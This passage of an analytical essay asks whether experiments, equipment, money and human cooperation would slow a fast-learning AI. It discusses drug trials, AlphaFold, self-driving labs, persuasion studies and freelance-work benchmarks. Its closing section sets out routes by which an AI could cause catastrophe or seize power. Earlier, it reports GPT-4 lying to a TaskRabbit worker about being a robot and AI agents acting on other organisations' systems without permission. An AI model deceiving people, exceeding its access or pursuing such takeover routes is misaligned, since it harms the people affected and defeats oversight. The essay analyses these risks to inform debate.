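The eight years make sense only if counted from Einstein's mistaken 1911 prediction, since he completed the theory three and a half years before the eclipse. This both helps and hurts their argument. Einstein corrected his prediction by thinking, without any new measurement of starlight, but anyone who trusted his reasoning in 1911 would have had the wrong number.

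Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a civilisation with satellites could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks. That is true, but the first satellite didn't reach orbit until 1957. When American engineers launched an experimental navigation satellite in 1977, they included a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within about 1% of the prediction, and then switched the correction on. Because they had prepared for both possibilities, they didn't have to settle the question before the launch. This is much harder with a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because researchers can't design one pill and later adjust it to fit whichever theory of the cause proves correct.

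### One contaminated sample among 1,024

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 samples, exactly one of which is contaminated, and each test takes three days. Testing them one after another could take more than eight years.

The laboratory could instead mix material from half the samples and test the mixture. If the test is positive, the contaminated sample is in that half, and if not, it is in the other. The laboratory then divides the remaining 512 samples the same way. After ten tests, one sample is left, and the search has taken 30 days.

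A better design takes three days. The laboratory numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepares one pool for each digit. Each sample goes into the pools for the digits that are 1 in its number. Sample 5, for example, is 0000000101, so it goes into the pools for the first and third digits from the right. If only those two pools test positive, sample 5 is the contaminated one.

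Both methods use ten tests. The pools are faster because the laboratory can prepare all of them before it has any results, but preparing them in advance also makes the design more fragile. If samples 2 and 5 were both contaminated, the first three pools would test positive and the laboratory would wrongly identify sample 7. The halving method would still find one of the contaminated samples. The laboratory could guard against this error by adding ten more pools for the samples whose digits are 0. If both pools for the same digit tested positive, more than one sample must be contaminated.

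A fast thinker would be very good at designing experiments like this, but it can design them only if it knows the possible answers in advance. A chemist who gets an unexpected blue powder has to find out what it is before deciding what to do with it.

### When the waiting is part of the measurement

Testing more subjects at once cannot shorten an experiment that measures how long something lasts. Five-year survival is the share of patients who are alive five years after a diagnosis or treatment. A trial with a million patients would measure it very precisely but would still take five years.

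Ageing research has the same difficulty, because researchers testing whether a drug makes mice live longer have to wait for the mice to die. In 2009, Harrison and colleagues reported that rapamycin extended the lives of mice even when treatment began at 600 days of age. The age at which 90% of the mice had died was 14% higher for treated females and 9% higher for treated males than for untreated mice of the same sex.

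Experiments on monkeys take much longer. In the late 1980s, two American research groups began studying whether eating less would make rhesus monkeys live longer. One reported in 2009 that eating less reduced deaths from age-related diseases, and the other reported in 2012 that it didn't improve survival. The groups had used different diets and started the monkeys at different ages, which may explain the disagreement. A better thinker might have noticed these differences at the start and avoided losing twenty years to them.

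Researchers can sometimes save time by measuring a proxy, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but it may mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths among patients whose irregular beats they had suppressed. It gave nearly 1,500 such patients either one of the drugs or a placebo, and 63 of those on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

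A learner who thought of a new proxy for ageing would have to compare it with how long people live. Some hospitals and research projects have stored blood from people who have since died, so this doesn't always require a new study lasting decades. The learner might be able to check a new blood test within weeks, if the old samples still contained whatever the test measured.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

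In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biology researcher, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much someone smarter would help with a task. The idea is the same as for an air force, where hiring another pilot helps only if there is a spare plane.

Amodei lists five things that can limit how much greater intelligence helps. The outside world may respond slowly, or there may not be enough data. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and ethics restrict what people can do, and physics makes some things impossible. He expects these limits to hold back a very capable AI at first, but thinks it would gradually find ways around many of them. For example, it might develop a cell test to replace a slow animal experiment.

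Dario Amodei guesses that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for over half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

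The second argument is better than the first. People who make several discoveries may be unusually clever, but they may also have the best-equipped laboratories and the most money, partly because of their first discovery.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent if experiments can run in parallel. Suppose a discovery takes three rounds of experiments, each lasting four months. With enough laboratories, researchers could make a thousand such discoveries in the first year, but any discovery that depends on one of those would have to wait until the second year.

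Critics disagree about whether Amodei expects too much or too little. Chollet, the creator of the ARC benchmarks, suggested in posts quoted by Asia Times that intelligence has an upper limit, and that increasing it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI progress depends on many components, any of which could slow down the rest, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think the need for experiments is a much weaker constraint than it seems. None of them gives a figure for biology to compare with Amodei's, which he himself calls a guess.

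*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay about risks, repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, Amodei said that "profound progress in the near future" was possible on diseases. His company sells AI to biologists, so he has a financial reason for optimism.

### How long drug trials take

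Drug trials would still take years even if choosing which drug to test took no time. The American industry group BIO examined drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that getting from the first human trial to approval took an average of 10.5 years.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly to test safety | 2.3 years |
| Phase II, an early test of whether the drug works | 3.6 years |
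| Phase III, a larger test | 3.3 years |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years |

Fewer than one in twelve drugs that entered Phase I trials were approved. Because each failure can waste years, a fast thinker might save more time by choosing better drugs than by shortening the trials.

AI has already helped with the earlier work. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a drug target for a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design the drug, rentosertib. The company says it had a candidate ready for further testing within about 18 months. Human testing began in 2021, and the results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025. The results were encouraging, but patients took the drug for only 12 weeks, and a trial that small can't establish how well the drug works or how safe it is.

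Amodei points out that drugs that work very well can get through trials much faster. COVID vaccines took about nine months, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough. Moderna's vaccine is a good test of this claim because the company and American government scientists settled on its design two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020. Regulators didn't authorise it until December.

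The main trial gave 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them caught COVID. 185 people who got the placebo became ill, compared with only 11 who got the vaccine. A trial with ten times as many volunteers would have had enough cases much sooner.

More volunteers wouldn't have shortened the rest of the trial. The two doses were four weeks apart, and the regulator wanted at least half the volunteers followed for two months after the second dose, in case of side effects. Together these steps take about three months. Even a very fast thinker would have had to accept less evidence of safety to authorise the vaccine within two months, though that might have been worth it in a pandemic.

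### AlphaFold and the data it needed

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best example of a computer replacing experiments. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 competition that checked predictions against unpublished measurements, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

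Amodei presents AlphaFold as evidence of what AI can do for biology. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out that AlphaFold's strength comes from specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. Both are right. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures in a public database that scientists had been adding to since 1971. DeepMind couldn't have trained it without those measurements, but the trained model made millions of further measurements less necessary.

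Researchers have measured far fewer structures for RNA than for proteins. In a 2022 competition to predict RNA shapes, the best predictions came from teams that didn't rely on the methods behind AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

A fast learner who wanted an AlphaFold for batteries would therefore have to find or create a large collection of measurements first. This wouldn't necessarily take fifty years, because the learner could choose the most useful measurements and have machines make them day and night.

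### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, such as the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. In 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that the lab hadn't discovered any new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders quickly, but the software had misinterpreted some of the results. Many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the software had assumed.

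Other laboratories have found ways to get more data from each experiment. A typical system mixes chemicals, waits for the reaction to finish, and measures the result. In 2025, Delgado-Licona, Abolhasani and colleagues at North Carolina State University described a system that continuously changes the mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time, although the chemicals reacted no faster.

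In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The laboratory tested over 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost by 40%, though these were the companies' own results and concerned a single protein. The tests took place in only six rounds, so GPT-5 had just a few chances to learn from the results and change its approach.

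AI can also reduce the number of tests by making better guesses. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 different targets, and more than 20% of the designs worked in laboratory tests. At a success rate of exactly 20%, testing 20 designs would give about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. But the rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. If a model can't design a protein for a particular target, testing more of its designs is unlikely to help.

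It is not always clear how new an AI's designs are. In 2025, King and colleagues reported that AI models trained on DNA had designed working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) disputes that these were really novel. It compares the model to one trained on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, that then writes a poem about a sailor and an albatross.

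Self-driving laboratories work best when they repeat similar steps thousands of times. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost instinctively. Many participants in the novice trial also failed at this kind of task.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

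Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in 2026 and soon claimed a discovery. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude found the enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from scientists.

The company had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a search through 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected about 3,500 systems to examine more closely, then narrowed these to 20. One copy noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences, similar to those in CRISPR, next to the gene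 for one enzyme.

Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) says other researchers had already described the enzyme in 2021, in a virus from American pig farms, but hadn't mentioned the repeats. The repeats had been in the published DNA for five years, where anyone could have found them. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that the data for a discovery may already exist.

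Infobae also describes a follow-up test of seven Claude models. The four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time when the researchers put the DNA directly into the prompt. One model's success rate fell to 32% when they supplied the DNA as files with analysis software. In 39% of its attempts, that model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat.

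Anthropic then found further evidence in an experiment other scientists published in 2022. Those scientists had recorded the RNA that bacteria produced during infection by a similar virus, and some of it came from the repeats. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists also put the repeats into *E. coli* and detected the RNA there. They haven't yet shown that the enzyme copies RNA into DNA, or what the system does for the virus. People carried out all the laboratory work, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

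A few days after Anthropic's announcement, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that he and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen already knew about these systems. Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and noticed the repeats more than a year before the announcement. He had also analysed the same 2022 experiment. He hadn't published the work, but he had shared drafts with Claude while using it to write and program.

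Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre told CNN he can't show that his work reached the model. He thinks a more likely explanation is that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the company suggests. They gave Claude five examples of the enzymes to start from, and Zimmer notes that they didn't publish their exact prompts. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many researchers in the field already knew about the systems.

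It is therefore uncertain how much of the discovery Claude made by itself, but the search was clearly fast. Anthropic says that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for similar work. However, if finding out what the system does takes another two years in the laboratory, saving two months at the beginning shortens the project only slightly.

The history of CRISPR suggests that the next step can take much longer than that. Japanese researchers reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but nobody showed until 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses. The delay was mostly because few people were interested in the repeats. AI might prevent a similar delay by suggesting good experiments early, but someone would still have to grow the bacteria and infect them.

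### When the experiments are computations

AI research is unusual because its experiments run on computers. Researchers test a new training method by training a model with it, so they don't have to wait for anything to grow or wear out. But a researcher who has a thousand ideas in an afternoon can't test them all if there are only enough chips to test ten.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress under these conditions. It defines algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

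Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then help find even better algorithms. In their basic model, this process accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when algorithms are already 1% better. It is usually below 1 because the easiest ideas tend to come first. The term *b* is the percentage by which the pace rises when AI is 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1% better.

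Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year unless the company adds people or chips. If *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up even without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate with real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since companies began using coding agents. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% gain about four times. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect has recently been getting stronger. They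 stress that the data and the model are very uncertain.

A shortage of chips could weaken the effect again by reducing *b*. How much depends on whether clever researchers can make up for having fewer chips. They can test ideas on small models, write more efficient code and stop unpromising experiments early. But some methods that improve a small model don't improve a large one, so researchers eventually have to test them on a large model. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data from four AI companies. Their results suggested that research effort could easily replace chips, but when they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, they got the opposite result.

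Adding more AI researchers may not help as much as it seems, either. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many chairs. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Copies of one model might duplicate discoveries especially often because they share blind spots.

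Still, a company short of chips can buy more and run more experiments as soon as it installs them, whereas a company that studies ageing has to wait just as long for its mice to grow old, however many it buys.

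## Equipment, money and the cooperation of other people

A learner needs money and a willing seller to buy chips, lab mice or battery cells. A child who has read everything about batteries and knows which hundred cells to test still needs the right chemicals, a very dry room to assemble the cells in, and machines to charge and discharge them. A chemical supplier would probably refuse to sell to a ten-year-old.

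### What the child and the AI each lack

The child has a body, so it can walk into a shop, carry a box and hold a soldering iron. The law also recognises it as a person. But in many countries a child can cancel most contracts it signs, so few businesses will rent it a workshop or lend it money. A willing parent could solve most of these problems by signing for the child. If no adult helps, the child can wait until it turns eighteen.

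The law generally treats an AI, whatever its age, as software that somebody owns, so a person or company has to open any bank account it uses. An AI can receive cryptocurrency without a bank. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI that posted on social media, but the AI's creator looked after the money.

Thousands of copies of the AI can run at once, but each has to act through networks, machines or people. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated the website for GPT-4.

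AI systems are also getting better at using machines. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that its November 2026 model, Claude Fable 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. In a company video, the model controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Anthropic also reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These are the company's claims about its own product, and somebody still had to supply the robots and the electronic parts.

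### Knowledge that only insiders have

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in late 2023 that private knowledge will prevent any single AI from taking over the world (*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Understanding AI). He says chess misled people about AI. Both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so a program with more computing power can always play better. Inventing a product or running a company depends at least as much on knowledge as on computing power, and knowledge of one subject is often useless in another, as expertise in French literature is for designing a rocket.

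Lee compares an AI to a physics student who reaches the limits of what physicists know after 20 textbooks and would gain little from another 180. Much of the remaining knowledge is in people's heads and in private databases. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper may know that the road outside floods every spring or that one supplier always delivers late, and nobody has put either fact online.

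Lee also argues that inventors learn by trial and error, which is slow and requires help. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee says people won't help with this kind of work unless they understand what they are doing and why. He expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, with none able to dominate the rest.

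AlphaZero learned which chess moves are worth considering by playing 44 million games, but nobody can run 44 million accurate copies of a negotiation with a supplier. One reader had argued that a program could handle the real world as it handles chess, because the world also follows fixed rules, the laws of physics, and chess also has far more possible games than any computer could check.

Lee suspected that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know, but in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. His argument partly allows for this, because mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules and a clear result. However, the same few general models now lead in programming, mathematics and much office work, which is harder to reconcile with his expectation of many specialised AIs.

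Some scattered knowledge is also easier to collect than Lee suggests. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business for him. The model read agendas from 201 city and county governments to find out which were planning parks and water projects. The agendas were public, but few salespeople would read all of them. Mollick also asked it to turn a small keyboard into a games console. He could find no public instructions, so the model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to do it.

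Neither method would reveal what a company keeps on its own computers. Somebody inside would have to share it with the AI, as many companies already do when they give an AI their files to work on.

### Practice that only the economy can provide

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI needs this kind of work to become generally capable. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. He is replying to the common idea that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly become better than people at everything, perhaps without leaving the data centre.

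Reed believes AI gets good at what it can practise. He cites a company that sells training exercises to AI developers and says an engineer spends about a week on each one to correct a single weakness. For most jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the work itself. Learning to predict every word of a president's biography would not teach a model how to win an election. Programming is the exception because the text programmers write is the work.

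If he is right, better sample efficiency won't solve the problem, because even a learner who needs only one example still has to get it. Reed doubts that simulation can supply it, because a business depends on what customers want, and they often don't know what they want until someone offers it. He compares the isolated AI to himself before a game of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

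One obvious reply to Reed is that the AI could be deployed knowing little about business and then learn very quickly. Reed asks how its developers could tell which learning method worked best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This point is weaker than his others. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people, which suggests that developers can improve the ability to learn using artificial problems, though those games are much simpler than a market. If Anthropic's description is accurate, Fable 5.2's progress on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for is also evidence that skill sometimes transfers further than Reed expects.

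Another reply is that AI does need real experience but could get some quickly. If a million copies each spend an hour with a customer, together they collect as much experience as a person gets in 500 years of full-time work. The developer would need the customers' permission to use the records, and would then have to train the model on them. But hour-long conversations can't show whether the advice still looks good a year later.

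Reed acknowledges that AI companies could also build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he thinks this would be slow and expensive. A commenter on his essay suggests that companies will start with industries where AI is easy to introduce, and that general ability will grow from there.

On any of these accounts, AI would do much of its learning in front of customers, which could give people more warning than progress inside a data centre would. But each customer sees only a small part of what the AI can do, and only the company that collects the records sees all of it.

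### How well AI persuades people

An AI with no money or hands can still ask people for help. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can persuade people. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated the policy again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

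| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All the shifts are relative to people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The debaters included four world champions, who could prepare in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place.

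Speed explains much of the AI's advantage. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost immediately, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. An AI restricted to the debaters' length and speed did no better than coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were very bad at noticing the false ones. A child who typed at an ordinary speed wouldn't have this advantage, however much the child had read.

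The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a fundraising company raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

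Giving away 21 pence is also a much smaller favour than most of those an AI would need. A technician who lends a stranger an expensive machine, for example, may lose their job. The participants had agreed to take part in a survey and were talking to strangers, so the results are weak evidence of whether an AI could compete with a colleague someone has trusted for years.

An AI can make up for a low success rate by asking more people. If one person in a thousand would agree to a request, asking 5,000 gives it a 99% chance of finding at least one. But almost all the others would refuse, and any of them might report it, so asking strangers on a large scale is likely to attract attention when the request is one most people would find alarming.

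### Earning money

Ordinary paid work attracts less suspicion, and researchers can test whether AI does it well enough. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, in 29 hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best AI completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, says the best score doubles every three months. That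 pace can't last much longer, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

A rough calculation suggests that AI might already be able to make a profit. The projects were worth about $600 each, so an agent that completed 41.3% of them would earn about $248 per attempt, if it did equally well on cheap and expensive ones. That is more than the $150 per project that the researchers let Fable 5 spend. However, the agent would disappoint nearly six clients in ten, and bad reviews would soon put off new ones. Running a thousand copies at once would also require finding a thousand clients.

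The agent may be unable to identify which of its projects are good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of the human experts. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. A model that practised against such a judge could learn to produce convincing pictures instead of good designs, which is the difficulty Reed describes.

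The benchmark leaves out physical work, dealing with clients and projects whose success takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. An AI trying to gain money and influence would have to do all three. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that even high scores on such tests wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

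There is less evidence about running a business. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model manage a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. People stocked the shelves for it. It found unusual suppliers when customers asked, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave a discount to almost anyone who wanted one, and lost money. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, it did not accept.

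That model is now far out of date. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas, chose to sell early news of construction projects to equipment salespeople, and produced the first issues and a marketing plan. This was a much more competent start than the office shop had, but the business won't earn anything until salespeople pay for the news.

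### Why more code has not meant much more software

Software companies have already found that much of the gain from doing tasks faster can be lost before it results in something people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It compared people who had started to use AI tools with similar people a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for programmers who used all three kinds of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

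| What the programmers produced | Compared with working without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. It would be 0 for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes can't replace a missing right one.

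A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how severe the limit is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished software, A is the code that AI supplies and H is human effort. The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A and H both start at 1, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and an unlimited contribution raises it by only 26%. For comparison, under Amdahl's law, finishing half of a project instantly makes the whole twice as fast.

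The researchers also looked at four places where people get apps, including Apple's and Google's stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

The study wasn't an experiment, and programmers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways the matching didn't account for. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. People could become less of a bottleneck if AI gets good enough that they stop checking its work. An AI acting for itself wouldn't have to wait for a reviewer, though it would still have to wait for customers if its plan depended on them.

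### Which routes to catastrophe need more than reading

A learner that meant to cause great harm would face these obstacles to different degrees, depending on what it tried to do.

| Route | Slowest remaining step | Who controls that step |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Beating active defenders and causing lasting harm outside computers | Software companies and network operators |
| Mass persuasion | Reaching enough people, often enough | Online platforms, AI companies and the audience |
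| Weapons of a known type | Getting materials, equipment and practical skill | Suppliers, laboratories and governments |
| Novel weapons | Finding out by experiment what works | Laboratories |
| Gradual economic power | Winning customers, property and legal control | Customers, owners, courts and regulators |

Optimists about warning time expect these steps to delay an AI long enough for others to notice and respond. Pessimists expect the AI to find a way around the steps, or expect people to overlook the signs.

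Network attacks probably offer the least warning, since an AI can learn, practise and carry them out on computers. Optimists point out that defenders can use the same skills. The latest version of Claude Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but looser safeguards, found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer saying that each round of searching the Firefox browser with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Anthropic checks organisations that apply to use Mythos for security work. Its Enterprise customers can use the model through a code-scanning tool without applying. Both arrangements may help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

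Pessimists reply that finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and a hospital may take months to install an update. Checking customers also doesn't stop an AI that acts without a customer's instructions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had acted on other organisations' systems without permission. Still, most network attacks don't kill anyone. To cause mass deaths, an attack would have to disrupt something people need to stay alive, and keep it disrupted while engineers tried to restore it.

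The AI already has the skill for mass persuasion, but reaching people is slow. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms check who their users are, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes in a political argument with a stranger. A widely used AI would already have an audience, though, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The persuasive effects mostly disappeared within months, so to have a lasting influence an AI would have to keep talking to the same people, which could give researchers and journalists time to notice. But a temporary effect can still change a vote if it lasts until the election.

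For weapons of a known type, much of the basic science is already written down, and the hard part is doing the work, as most participants in the novice laboratory trial found. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, and governments restrict the most dangerous materials, so an attempt may leave traces before it succeeds. People who are optimistic about warning time rely on those traces. Pessimists worry less about novices than about groups that already have skilled staff and equipment and lack only some expertise, which an AI could provide without the group placing an unusual order. They also point out that the trial used models from mid-2025.

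A new weapon needs everything that a known weapon does, and somebody must first find out whether the idea works. Lee made this objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined a superintelligence secretly building tiny robots. Bostrom replied that a cleverer designer could choose a structure that works even if some measurements are wrong, as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. Lee answered, in Understanding AI, that a good idea is only about 1% of an invention. Both could be right about different designs, because an engineer can allow for a slightly uncertain measurement but not for an unknown effect.

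Evidence from current models favours the optimists for now. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from Anthropic's tests, in which teams of experts had 16 hours to develop scientific plans with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agrees, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have crossed it, and doubts that this kind of test will reveal a dangerous model in advance.

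Building up economic power gradually is usually the slowest route. An AI that started with $1,000 and doubled its money every month would have about a billion dollars after 20 months, but no ordinary business grows that fast for that long. If it doubled its money every year, it would need 20 years. The AI would also need people to own its property and sign its contracts, and a court could freeze its accounts. Lee expects competition between many companies and their AIs to keep any one of them from taking control.

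Pessimists agree that this would take years but doubt that anyone would treat it as a warning. A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers, and later its staff, is making ordinary business decisions that may well save it money. Reed thinks AI companies may take over one industry after another to get the experience their models need. By the time people saw a danger, they might depend on the AI for their wages and food deliveries, and switching it off could do them serious harm.
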